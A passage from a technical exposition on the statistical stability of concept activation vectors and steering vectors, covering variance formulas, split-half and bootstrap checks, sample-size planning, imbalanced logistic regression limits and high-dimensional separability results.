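D equals d if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance is in one direction. For normally distributed errors, |e|² has a standard deviation of T√(2/D), and the inner product of two independent errors has a standard deviation of T/√D. Both are small compared with T when D is large. In the running example, D is 2,048, and the cosine with δ varies around 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

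Even mild correlations can make D much smaller than d. In the earlier example of 1,000 activations with pairwise correlations of 0.1, one eigenvalue is about 101 and all the others are 0.9, so D is only 91.

In an extreme case, |δ|² is still 36 and T is still 81.9, but the error is confined to four directions perpendicular to δ, with equal variance in each. The cosine between a CAV and δ then falls between 0.40 and 0.84 in 90% of samples. About one in six pairs of independent CAVs has a negative cosine, so comparing a single pair would give very little information about r.

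The approximation also requires δ · e to be small compared with |δ|². The variance of δ · e is δᵀCov(w)δ, which is large if the concept lies along a direction in which activations vary a lot. Suppose the concept raises all 1,000 correlated activations equally, with |δ|² = 36 and 50 examples per class. The standard deviation of δ · e is then 12, a third of |δ|², compared with 1.2 in the running example.

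A similar quantity appears in the theory of learning from few examples. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* applies a formula by Sorscher and colleagues for the error of a classifier that has seen m examples of each concept. One of the formula's noise terms is 1/(Dm), where D is the number of independent directions in which a concept's activations vary. For a given total variance, a larger D means less noise along any one direction.

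### Estimating the angle from one sample

The analyst can estimate the trace of Σ_c from the squared distances between the concept activations a_i and their average:

tr(Σ_c) ≈ (1/(n_c − 1)) Σ_i |a_i − m_c|²

The same calculation on the non-concept examples gives tr(Σ_r), and the two traces give an estimate of T without computing a d × d matrix. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, and it is precise when the variance is spread over many dimensions, because the errors in the individual variances average out. In the running example, with 50 examples per class, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with a T of 81.9.

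The signal |δ|² needs more care. The squared length of the CAV averages |δ|² + T, so an analyst who uses it as the signal counts the noise as signal. In the running example |w|² is about 118, and putting 118 in place of 36 in the cosine formula gives 0.77 instead of 0.55. Subtracting T corrects this:

|δ|² ≈ |w|² − T

r ≈ 1 − T/|w|²

This subtraction is unreliable in small samples because it finds a small difference between two large numbers. With 50 examples per class, the corrected signal is 36 with a standard deviation of 3.5. With 10 per class, T is 410 and the corrected signal's standard deviation is about 14. With five per class, the standard deviation is 28, and the corrected signal is negative in about one sample in ten. When it is negative, the analyst cannot distinguish the mean difference from noise in that sample and should report this instead of an angle. These errors are larger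 when the effective dimension is small.

Estimating the effective dimension is harder. A covariance matrix estimated from n examples has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so the variance looks concentrated in fewer directions than it is. In the running example, with 50 examples per class, the formula for D gives about 94 instead of 2,048 when applied to the sample covariances. To avoid this bias, the analyst can split each class in two and estimate Cov(w) from each half, still dividing by the full class sizes n_c and n_r. The trace of the product of the two estimates is an unbiased estimate of tr(Cov(w)²).

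### Checking by bootstrap

The bootstrap simulates repeated sampling using the existing data. The analyst draws n_c concept examples with replacement from the existing ones, does the same for the non-concept examples, recomputes the CAV, and repeats this a few hundred times. The total variance of these vectors estimates T.

For the difference of means, the bootstrap estimate should be close to the one from the traces, so a large discrepancy usually means a programming error. With n examples in each class, the bootstrap estimate is low by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is a shortfall of 2% for 50 examples and 20% for five. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the spread of a sensitivity score.

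Cosines between bootstrap vectors overstate stability. Each bootstrap vector varies around w instead of δ, so the error in w counts as part of the signal. The expected cosine b between two bootstrap vectors is about |w|²/(|w|² + T), which in the running example is 0.59, almost twice the true value of 0.31. Solving for r corrects it:

r ≈ 2 − 1/b

A value of b at or below 0.5 therefore indicates no detectable signal, although a cosine of 0.5 in 2,048 dimensions might look like good agreement.

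### Checking by halves

A split-half check avoids this problem because its two vectors share no examples. The analyst divides each class at random into halves, computes a CAV from each half, and takes the cosine h between them. Each CAV uses half the data and so has twice the total variance, which gives

h ≈ |δ|²/(|δ|² + 2T)

To find r for the full sample, solve for T and substitute:

r ≈ 2h/(1 + h)

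Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to judge a test's reliability from its two halves. In the running example h is 0.18, so r is 0.31 and the cosine with δ is 0.55, as before.

The value of h depends on how the examples are split into halves, so the analyst should average it over many random splits. Averaging removes the variation between splits but not the variation from drawing this particular sample. With 10 examples per class, the expected value of h is only 0.04, and sampling noise alone can make the measured value zero or negative.

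### Examples that share a source

The trace formula, the bootstrap and random halves all treat the examples as independent, so they can give similar results that are all wrong. Frames from one video, crops of one photograph or recordings of one speaker resemble each other, so a hundred of them contain less information than a hundred unrelated examples.

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, ran a split-half check that takes this into account. He studied Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, and computed directions for four emotions by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech from the average for each emotion. The 800 clips per emotion came from only ten speakers, so he put five speakers in each half to keep any voice from appearing in both.

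At a layer with 4,096 activations, the two directions for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, and the two for "happy" had a cosine of 0.60. By the Spearman–Brown formula, directions from all ten speakers would have a cosine of about 0.89 with δ for "angry" and 0.87 for "happy". The "happy" direction from one half was almost as close to the "surprise" direction from the other half, with a cosine of 0.59, as it was to the other "happy" direction, so an analyst could hardly tell the two emotions apart from these vectors. "Sad" was much more distinct. The cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the direction for any other emotion.

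Suppose that k speakers contribute equally to n clips of each emotion. The total variance then has two parts:

T = B/k + W/n

B is the total variance of the emotion's direction from one speaker to another, and W is the part due to differences between clips of the same speaker. More clips from the same ten people reduce only the W part. If B/k is the larger part, the analyst needs more speakers. Likewise, the bootstrap should resample whole speakers, videos or photographs instead of single clips, frames or crops. With only a few sources, even this bootstrap gives a poor estimate of T.

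Shared examples can also make different concepts look alike. Suppose two concepts in the running example have perpendicular mean differences, and the analyst uses the same 50 non-concept examples for both. Both CAVs then contain the same error from m_r, which adds tr(Σ_r)/n_r = 41 to their inner product and raises their expected cosine from 0 to 41/118 = 0.35. Kuli found that cosines between emotions were higher when the directions came from the same speakers, and he attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity to the shared voices. Using separate non-concept examples for each concept, drawn from separate sources, removes this effect.

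### Solving for the number of examples

Suppose the analyst wants the CAV to have a cosine of at least c with δ. Solving the cosine formula for T gives the largest total variance that allows it:

T = |δ|²(1/c² − 1)

With n examples in each class, T is (tr(Σ_c) + tr(Σ_r))/n, so

n = (tr(Σ_c) + tr(Σ_r))/|δ|² × c²/(1 − c²)

The running example requires the following numbers:

| Cosine with δ | Cosine between two CAVs | Examples per class | Concept examples if non-concept examples are unlimited |
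|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 109 | 55 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 202 | 101 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 485 | 243 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1,053 | 527 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 5,604 | 2,802 |

An analyst who already has an estimate of r from a split-half check can skip the traces. Both class sizes need to grow by a factor of

((1 − r)/r) × (c²/(1 − c²))

With r = 0.305 from 50 examples per class and a target of c = 0.9, the factor is 9.7, which again gives 485.

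If the concept set cannot grow, the analyst can solve for the non-concept examples alone:

n_r = tr(Σ_r)/(T − tr(Σ_c)/n_c)

where T is the largest allowed total variance. With 50 concept examples and a target of 0.65, T can be at most 49.2. The concept examples already account for 41.0 of this, so about 248 non-concept examples are enough. For a target of 0.7 the limit on T is 37.5 and the denominator is negative, so no number of non-concept examples will do.

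These numbers are only as accurate as the estimate of |δ|². In the running example, a pilot sample of 50 per class gives a signal of 36 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Shifting the signal by one standard deviation changes the required number of examples from 485 to about 440 or 540. With a pilot of 10 per class, the range is about 350 to 800. It is safer to plan with a signal one standard deviation below the estimate, then recompute r after collecting the new examples.

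Matched pairs can considerably reduce the number of examples needed. If each concept example has a partner that differs only in the concept, such as the same photograph with and without a timestamp, the CAV is the average of n differences. Anything the partners share cancels out, and the CAV's covariance is the covariance of one difference divided by n. In the running example, if the partners' activations have a correlation of 0.8, T falls from 81.9 to 16.4 with 50 pairs, and the cosine with δ rises from 0.55 to 0.83.

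Language model researchers often use such pairs to compute steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions to compare vectors computed from fewer pairs with a reference vector computed from 500. For most of the sets, the cosine similarity to the reference vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and reached 0.95 with 150.

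The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which makes the agreement look better than it is. Even without any signal, the average of 100 pairs would have a cosine of √(100/500) = 0.45 with the average of all 500. If V is the total variance of a single pair's difference, the expected squared cosine between the two averages is

(|δ|² + V/500)/(|δ|² + V/100)

A cosine of 0.90 then implies that V is about 31 times |δ|² and that the cosine between the 100-pair vector and δ is 0.87. The overlap therefore makes little difference here, and 100 pairs give a fairly stable direction for most of Braun's question sets. In the running example, 100 unpaired examples per class would give a cosine of only 0.68.

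## Variance of logistic-regression and support-vector CAVs

Logistic regression and the SVM find their vectors by minimising a loss, so no short formula gives the variance of the result. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse the limit in which the number of non-concept examples n_r grows without bound while the concept examples and the dimension d stay fixed. This resembles common practice, where concept examples are scarce and random ones are plentiful. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a logistic-regression CAV eventually falls as 1/n_r, as it does for the difference of means. For many CAVs, however, the proof applies only at sample sizes too large to collect in practice.

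### What logistic regression converges to

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, studied the same limit for problems such as fraud detection, where one class is very rare. He used no penalty, and Wenkmann and Garreau add one. Write a_i for the concept activations, z_j for the non-concept activations, and p(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · a + b))) for the predicted probability of the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau maximise

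Σ_i log p(a_i) + Σ_j log(1 − p(z_j)) − (λ/2)|w|²

The penalty applies to the sum of the losses, not to their average, so adding examples does not strengthen it. At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to b and w are zero:

Σ_i p(a_i) + Σ_j p(z_j) = n_c

Σ_i (1 − p(a_i)) a_i − Σ_j p(z_j) z_j = λw

By the first equation, the predicted probabilities always add up to n_c. As n_r grows, the same total has to cover more and more examples, so b falls towards minus infinity and every probability shrinks towards zero. A small probability p(z) is almost exactly exp(b + w · z). The concept examples then contribute nothing to the first equation and n_c m_c to the second, where m_c is their average. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

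E[z exp(w · z)] / E[exp(w · z)] = m_c − (λ/n_c) w

where E is the average over all non-concept inputs. The left-hand side is the mean of the non-concept activations after weighting each by exp(w · z), an operation called exponential tilting. Without a penalty, w is the tilt that moves the non-concept mean onto the concept mean, which is Owen's result.

The concept examples therefore affect the limit only through their average. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active, with six measurements per compound. He replaced the 608 active compounds with a single point at their average, and every coefficient changed by less than a quarter of its standard error.

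Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, explain that the limiting vector best separates the non-concept distribution from the tilted one. Of all distributions with mean m_c, the tilted one is the closest to the non-concept distribution in relative entropy. The spread of the real concept activations around their mean does not affect the limiting vector.

If the non-concept activations are normally distributed, tilting moves their mean from μ_r to μ_r + Σ_r w and leaves their covariance unchanged. Substituting this into the equation above gives (Σ_r + (λ/n_c)I)w = m_c − μ_r, so

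w = (Σ_r + (λ/n_c) I)⁻¹ (m_c − μ_r)

This limit has the same form as the target of ridge regression, except that it uses the covariance of the non-concept class alone and divides the penalty by n_c. The penalty therefore weakens with more concept examples but not with more non-concept examples. In the two-dimensional example with correlated activations, the unpenalised direction was 39 degrees from δ. With λ = 1 and 50 concept examples whose average equals μ_c, the angle is still 38 degrees. The limit also includes the error in m_c, so here too a small concept set imposes a lower bound on the variance.

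### The assumptions

One of Wenkmann and Garreau's four assumptions is that the non-concept distribution surrounds m_c, meaning that in every direction from m_c some fixed share of the non-concept inputs lies at least a small distance away. Owen shows what can happen without a penalty when this assumption fails. He spread the non-concept values evenly between 0 and 1 and put two concept examples at 0.5 and 2. Their average is 1.25, and no weighting of the non-concept values can have that mean. The coefficient rose from 2.85 with 10 non-concept examples to 9.54 with 100,000 and showed no sign of settling.

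Wenkmann and Garreau call the condition weak and illustrate it by projecting the census network's activations onto two directions, but there could still be an empty region in other directions. Many layers set negative activations to zero, so if one activation is zero for every concept example, no non-concept example can lie below m_c in that direction. This could easily happen with 50 concept examples and thousands of activations.

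The penalty removes most of the danger. The penalised limit minimises

n_c log E[exp(w · (z − m_c))] + (λ/2)|w|²

which has exactly one finite solution whether or not the distribution surrounds m_c. The steps of Wenkmann and Garreau's proof do not use the surrounding condition either.

They also assume that very large activations are rare enough for exponentially weighted averages to be finite. Normal and bounded activations satisfy this, but the Cauchy distribution does not, because it produces extreme values too often. In Owen's counterexample, which uses that distribution, the coefficient fell to 0.00001 with 100,000 examples.

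The remaining two assumptions are that w converges to a fixed vector and that n_r exp(b) converges to a fixed number, with b measured from m_c. Wenkmann and Garreau assume this convergence. Glasserman and Li prove that w converges for unpenalised logistic regression and a family of related losses, but their proof requires the non-concept distribution to surround every concept example, not only their average.

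### The proof and the variance

The proof first replaces each small probability with its exponential approximation. Let w∞ be the limit of the fitted w as n_r grows. The derivative of the penalised likelihood is zero at the fitted w, and expanding it around w∞ expresses the error w − w∞ as the derivative at w∞ divided by the curvature. The curvature converges to a fixed matrix as n_r grows. The derivative at w∞ is a sum over independent non-concept examples, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem.

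The offset b complicates this step, because its own error is of the same order as the error in w. Wenkmann and Garreau use the equation for b to write its error in terms of the same non-concept examples, then combine the two. The result is that √n_r (w − w∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹VH⁻¹. After cancelling a common factor from their formulas,

t(z) = exp(w∞ · z)/E[exp(w∞ · z)]

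H = E[t(z)(z − q)(z − q)ᵀ] + (λ/n_c) I

V = E[t(z)²(z − q)(z − q)ᵀ]

where q = m_c − (λ/n_c)w∞ is the mean of the tilted distribution. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, had proved the version without a penalty.

Convergence to a normal distribution does not guarantee that the variance converges, because a few samples with very large errors could keep it high. Wenkmann and Garreau rule this out by adding the condition of uniform integrability. The total variance T is then approximately trace(H⁻¹VH⁻¹)/n_r.

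### How many examples the theorem needs

The weights t(z) average 1, but they can be very unequal. A non-concept example that looks like the concept has a large weight, and if the classes are far apart, such examples are extremely rare. The vector then depends on a handful of them. For normal activations,

V = exp(wᵀΣ_r w) (Σ_r + Σ_r w wᵀ Σ_r)

with w = w∞. The exponential factor grows very fast as the classes move apart. Take a single activation, with non-concept values of mean 0 and variance 1, a fixed concept average and no penalty. Logistic regression and the difference of means then converge to the same number, the distance between the averages, but they need very different numbers of non-concept examples to estimate it with a standard error of 10%:

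| Distance between averages | Logistic variance × n_r | n_r needed, logistic | n_r needed, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 540 | 100 |
| 2 | 273 | 6,800 | 25 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 900,000 | 11 |

Goldman and Zhang derive the formula used for the logistic columns. They say that at a distance of three standard deviations, an accuracy of 0.1 would take roughly 100 million examples. Their variance formula gives about 8 million for a standard error of 0.1, but either number is more than could be collected for most CAVs.

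High dimensions make the problem much worse. In the running example, with 2,048 activations and 50 concept examples, the squared distance between m_c and μ_r averages 36 + 41 = 77. Without a penalty, logistic regression again converges to the same vector as the difference of means, m_c − μ_r, but the formula puts its variance about exp(77), or 10³³, times higher. A factor this large means that the approximation is useless at any realistic sample size, and the actual variance at n_r = 300 is nowhere near that high.

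More than half of that exponent comes from noise in the concept average, which adds about d/n_c even if the concept has no effect on the activations. Without a strong penalty, the theorem is therefore useful in practice only when there are at least about as many concept examples as dimensions. With λ = 1 the exponent is still 74, and reducing it to 1 would require a λ of about 390.

An analyst can check for this problem by computing v_j = exp(w · z_j) on held-out non-concept examples. The ratio (Σ_j v_j)²/Σ_j v_j² estimates how many of these examples have substantial weight. If only a few out of hundreds do, the formula for T is not usable. A high ratio is weaker evidence that the formula is usable, because the sample may have missed rare examples with large weights.

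### The hinge loss

Wenkmann and Garreau also state a 1/n_r result for the hinge loss, the loss that a linear SVM minimises. Here they average the loss over all n = n_c + n_r examples and add (λ/2)|w|². As n_r grows, the concept examples' share of the average goes to zero, and the limiting objective is

E[max(0, 1 + w · z + b)] + (λ/2)|w|²

The limiting objective contains no concept examples. Its minimum is zero, at w = 0 and b = −1, where the classifier labels everything as non-concept. The theorem's covariance formula omits the offset b. Without an offset, the limiting vector is generally not zero, but it depends only on the non-concept activations. In either case, the SVM vector stabilizes around a value unrelated to the concept.

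The vector shrinks at a predictable rate when the classifier has an offset. At the minimum, λw equals 1/n times a weighted sum of concept examples minus a weighted sum of non-concept examples. The weights on each side have the same total, which is at most n_c. If no two activations are further apart than R, then

|w| ≤ n_c R/(λn)

The unscaled variance therefore goes to zero whether or not the direction converges. It does so slowly when the penalty is light. For n_c = 50, R = 10 and λ = 0.01, the upper bound on |w| is still above 100 at n_r = 300, so the shrinkage may not be visible in ordinary use.

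Giving both classes the same total weight keeps the concept in the objective. Wenkmann and Garreau do this in a theorem on Concept Activation Regions, a variant of CAVs that allows curved boundaries. The theorem also covers a linear SVM without an offset. If no activation vector is longer than K, then

T ≤ 2K²/(λ²n_r)

The proof starts by replacing one non-concept example and showing that the penalty stops the vector from moving by more than 2K/(λn_r). The Efron–Stein inequality, a standard result, then combines the limits for all n_r examples into a bound on the variance. The bound holds at any sample size and in any dimension, and the same argument works for logistic loss with equal class weights.

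The bound on T is often too loose to help. The squared length of this SVM's vector cannot exceed 4/λ, because a longer vector would give a higher objective value than w = 0. The bound on T is below 4/λ only when n_r exceeds K²/(2λ). For activations with a squared length of 2,048 and λ = 0.01, that requires more than 100,000 non-concept examples.

### The measured decline

To test the 1/n_r rule, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of non-concept examples from 10 to 300. For each number, they fitted 50 CAVs to separate random samples and computed the total variance of the 50 vectors. They drew the samples with replacement from pools ranging from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts, and repeated the procedure ten times. The models were ResNet-50 and three other image classifiers, the census network, a BERT sentiment classifier, the language model SmolLM2, and two models that combine images and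 text, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The image concepts were stripes, zigzags and dots, and the text concepts were groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.

Almost all of these fits had fewer examples than dimensions. The ResNet-50 layers have at least 512 activations and BERT-base has 768 per token, while n_r never exceeded 300. When n_r is no larger than the dimension d, the sample lies in a flat subspace, and Owen notes that a distribution confined to such a subspace surrounds no point. These samples do not violate the theorem's assumption, which concerns the whole population of inputs. But their averages approximate the population averages in the proof poorly, and only the penalty keeps the vector finite when a hyperplane can separate the classes perfectly. Any decline measured here is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem does not explain.

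The table compares the fitted curves a/n_r + b for the classifiers with those for the difference of means. If b were zero, T would fall by a factor of 30 between 10 and 300 examples. The last column gives the factor by which T falls over that range according to the fitted curves.

| Layer | Estimator | a | b | a/300 | Fall in T from 10 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Logistic | 7.71 | 0.0999 | 0.026 | 6.9 times |
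| ResNet-50, layer2 | Hinge | 3.01 | 0.488 | 0.010 | 1.6 times |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Difference of means | 7.24 | 0.0106 | 0.024 | 21 times |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | Logistic | 5.58 | 0.0643 | 0.019 | 7.5 times |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | Hinge | 2.12 | 0.538 | 0.007 | 1.4 times |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | Difference of means | 4.13 | 0.0000 | 0.014 | 30 times |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | Logistic | 4.02 | 0.121 | 0.013 | 3.9 times |
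| BERT, encoder layer 2 | Hinge | 2.69 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 2.2 times |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | Difference of means | 2.42 | 0.0000 | 0.008 | 30 times |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variance falls approximately as 1/n_r for every estimator, where n_r is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples should cut it tenfold. Their fits support this for the difference of means but not for logistic regression or the hinge loss. At the earlier ResNet-50 layer with 300 random examples, the constant term in the fit is about four times as large as the term that falls with n_r for logistic regression, and 49 times as large for the hinge loss. On the same curves, going from 30 to 300 examples cuts the variance by a factor of 2.8 for logistic regression and 1.2 for the hinge loss.

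According to the logistic fits for CLIP, variance falls six- to sevenfold as the number of examples increases from 10 to 300. Wenkmann and Garreau report the same downward trend for SmolLM2 and LLaVA but give no fitted constants. On the census network, the hinge constants lie between 0.30 and 0.70. The logistic results for that network are harder to use because the fit for "female" at one layer matches the difference-of-means fit to every printed digit, which suggests a copying error.

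### Why the curves flatten

The constants, which could have several causes, describe the best-fitting curve up to 300 examples. They are not evidence of a permanent floor, since the variance could keep falling slowly with more examples.

The constant terms in the logistic-regression fits may come partly from scaling the vectors to length 1. The fitted variances at 10 examples are all below or close to 1, as they would be for vectors of that length, although Wenkmann and Garreau do not say that they scaled them. Scaling would keep the variance from falling exactly as 1/n_r. For example, if the noise in the unscaled vector falls exactly as 1/n_r and equals the signal at n_r = 20, the scaled variance is about 20/(n_r + 20). This expression has no constant term, but fitting a/n_r + b to it at 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 examples gives a = 6.2 and b = 0.10, close to the logistic fit at ResNet-50's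 layer2.

If the vectors did have length 1, T is 1 minus the expected cosine between two runs, and the layer2 fits imply a cosine of 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.46 for the hinge loss at 60 random examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues also used 60 random images and measured average cosines of 0.59 to 0.70 and 0.13 to 0.53, respectively, across networks, so a length of 1 is plausible. But the difference-of-means curves do not bend in this way, and their vectors may have kept their original lengths. If so, the values of T are not comparable between estimators.

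Scaling cannot explain the hinge results, because on the same six sample sizes a scaled curve with a constant near 0.49 would have an a of about 5.4, not 3.0. The optimiser is a more likely cause. The usual TCAV software fits the SVM by stochastic gradient descent, and noise from the random order of the examples does not necessarily shrink as n_r grows. Wenkmann and Garreau found evidence that the optimiser matters little, but only for logistic regression on the census network.

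Both classifiers may also depend on a few unusual examples. The SVM uses only its support vectors, and logistic regression gives most weight to the non-concept examples that look most like the concept. These examples change with each new sample, so the vector can change considerably even when the class averages hardly move. The finite pools cannot be the cause, because draws with replacement are independent, so the variance of an average would still be proportional to 1/n_r.

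### The effect of other choices

Wenkmann and Garreau compared three layers of the census network. Variance fell as the sample size grew at all three layers, but its level depended on the layer, as it did on rescaling and the choice of optimiser. A sample size that works at one layer may therefore be too small at another.

A stronger penalty lowered the variance. Of the three values tested for C (0.25, 1 and 4), the scikit-learn setting that is inversely related to the penalty, the smallest gave the most stable vectors. The theory predicts this, since a larger λ increases H and shortens w∞, which reduces the exponential factor in V. But T also falls simply because the vector is shorter, so an analyst tuning the penalty should compare cosines between runs rather than T.

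They also measured computing time, which grew linearly with n_r for all three linear estimators and with the square of n_r for Concept Activation Regions. On the census data, the difference of means had the lowest variance for any given computing time. They recommend it for obtaining a stable direction, with as many non-concept examples as is practical. In support, they cite a 46-fold speed advantage over logistic regression, but Schmalwasser and colleagues measured that speedup relative to the SVM.

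The recommendation is sound if δ is the direction the analyst wants. Wenkmann and Garreau add that the methods converge towards comparable vectors, but the logistic limit, like the other classifier targets, generally differs in direction from m_c − μ_r.

An analyst who needs a classifier vector should measure its stability directly. The split-half check, which computes the cosine h between the two halves' vectors, still works. But the correction 2h/(1 + h) is unreliable here because it assumes that doubling the data halves T. On the fitted hinge curve for ResNet-50's layer2, going from 150 to 300 non-concept examples lowers T only from 0.508 to 0.498. Reporting h itself as a cautious estimate for the full sample is safer. The square root of h estimates the cosine between one half's vector and the classifier's own average direction, which may be far from δ.

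## Fitting a classifier with more dimensions than examples

Most CAVs are estimated from fewer examples than the layer has dimensions. In the running example, an analyst has 50 concept and 50 non-concept examples, and the layer has 2,048 activations. A linear classifier can always put all 100 examples on the correct side of its boundary, even if the layer carries no information about the concept. Infinitely many boundaries separate the examples perfectly, so the CAV depends on the choice of estimator and penalty.

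### Separating random labels

Suppose the analyst ignores the pictures and labels each of n activations by tossing a coin. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a count of how many of the 2ⁿ possible labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate perfectly. Call this number C(n, d). Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one activation at a time. If some separating hyperplane can pass through the new activation, a slight shift puts that activation on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d − 1) of the old labellings yield two. Therefore

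C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

Starting from C(1, d) = 2, this gives

C(n, d) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (n−1 choose i)

Dividing the number of separable labellings by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random labels are separable. This equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses, which is 1 when n is at most d and one half when n = 2d. A classifier with an offset has one more free parameter, so d + 1 replaces d. For the four corners of a square, the formula then gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. In the other two, opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

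A linear classifier can separate all 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings of 100 examples in 2,048 dimensions, and 99 dimensions would be enough. Perfect training accuracy only starts to be informative at around 4,100 examples, because the chance of separating random labels falls from 99.9% with 3,900 examples to 0.1% with 4,300. The formula for this chance assumes that any d or fewer activation vectors are linearly independent, where d is the number of dimensions. If some units are zero for every example, d should include only the dimensions that the sample spans.

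The training data also do not determine the label of a new picture. With a 101st example there are still fewer examples than dimensions, so some perfect separators put it in the concept class and others do not. Cover and Efron (1967) prove in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* that the directions separating a given labelling make up, on average, a share 1/C(n, d) of all directions. Here that share is one in 2¹⁰⁰, but the directions in it can still be far apart. The vectors perpendicular to all 100 activations form a space of at least 1,948 dimensions, and adding any of them to w changes no training score. If w is a combination of the activations, as ridge and SVM vectors are, adding a long enough perpendicular vector gives a vector almost 90 degrees from w that still makes no training errors.

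### Logistic regression without a penalty

If w separates the examples, doubling w and the offset moves every predicted probability closer to its label. The likelihood keeps rising as w grows, so no finite w maximises it. Software then stops at its iteration limit, unless the analyst has set a penalty. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, w grows and the loss comes almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary. The direction of w therefore approaches that of an SVM that allows no training errors.

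Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, work out when a finite solution exists. They let d and n grow with d/n fixed and assume normally distributed activations. For classes of equal size, the finite solution exists with probability approaching 1 if d/n is below

h = min over s of E[max(0, sV − Z)²]

and with probability approaching 0 if d/n is above it. Z is a standard normal variable. V is an example's label, 1 or −1, times its standardised activation along the true direction. If the labels are random, the minimum is at s = 0 and h is one half, which agrees with Cover's count. If the classes differ, V is mostly positive. A negative s then makes sV − Z mostly negative, and h falls.

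A real concept therefore makes the classes easier to separate and a finite solution less likely to exist. Unequal classes have the same effect. With a 90/10 split and no signal, the threshold for d/n is 0.255, or about four examples per dimension. Candès and Sur checked this threshold in simulations with 4,000 examples each. A finite solution existed in every trial with d/n below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate in High-dimensional Binary Response Generalized Linear Models* (2019) extends the threshold to other models for two-class data and to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal.

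Candès and Sur assume that the two classes together form one normal distribution, but in the running example each class is normal and their means are six standard deviations apart. Their argument also applies here, with V having mean 3 and variance 1. The threshold is then about 0.0032, so unpenalised logistic regression in this layer would need roughly 650,000 examples to have a finite solution.

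### Inflated coefficients

Even where the solution exists, textbook formulas can be badly wrong. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent variables, or five examples per variable, which many analysts would consider safe. The log-odds had a variance of 5. The fitted coefficients were centred on 1.499 times the true values. For variables with no effect, the coefficients had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the textbook formula gives 2.66. As a result, 10.8% of the p-values for these variables fell below 5%.

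The inflation makes predicted probabilities too extreme. An input with true log-odds of 2 has an 88% chance of belonging to the class, but multiplying the log-odds by 1.499 raises the predicted chance to 95%. The inflation doesn't affect the direction of the fitted vector, because it multiplies all coefficients by the same factor, but the extra variance does. With uncorrelated variables, the inflation and standard deviation imply a cosine of 0.84 between the fitted and true vectors, or an angle of 32 degrees. At ten examples per variable, Sur and Candès calculate an inflation of 1.168 and a standard deviation of 3.35, which imply an angle of 22 degrees.

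They obtain the inflation and the standard deviation from three equations whose only inputs are d/n and the variance of the log-odds. To estimate that variance, they take smaller and smaller subsamples until the classes separate, then read the variance off the threshold curve. The predictions also held for simulated genetic variables that take only the values 0, 1 and 2. But the equations have a unique solution only where a finite estimate exists, which excludes nearly all CAVs. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that the corrections do not apply outside that region.

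### Letting d and n grow together

A penalty gives a finite vector at any sample size. Dobriban and Wager (2015, *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*) predict how good that vector is, again letting d and n grow in a fixed ratio, which may be above 1. They also hold fixed the squared length of δ and the distribution of the eigenvalues of Σ, the covariance matrix that both classes share. They assume that the concept has a small, independent random effect on every activation, so their theory may be inaccurate if only a few activations carry the concept.

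They study regularised discriminant analysis, which computes

w = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹(m_c − m_r)

where Σ̂ is the covariance matrix estimated within the classes. Ridge regression with an offset gives the same direction, up to a small adjustment of λ. How well w classifies depends on the gap between the average scores of the two classes, w · δ, and the variance of the scores within a class, wᵀΣw. Both are sums over many directions, so their randomness averages out as d and n grow. Their limits depend on Σ only through averages such as

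m = (1/d) Σ_j 1/(ℓ_j + λ)

where ℓ_j are the eigenvalues of Σ̂. An analyst can compute m from the sample.

When Σ is the identity matrix and the classes are of equal size, the result is

cos(w, δ) = |δ|/√(|δ|² + 4d/n) × √((1 + (d/n)λm²)/(1 + (d/n)m))

The first factor is the cost of estimating the class means. Since 4d/n equals the total variance T of the difference of means, it is the same cosine as before, 0.55 for 100 examples. The second factor is the cost of estimating Σ. In the running example, the formula gives these cosines with δ:

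| Examples in total | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | Unlimited penalty (difference of means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 20,480 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

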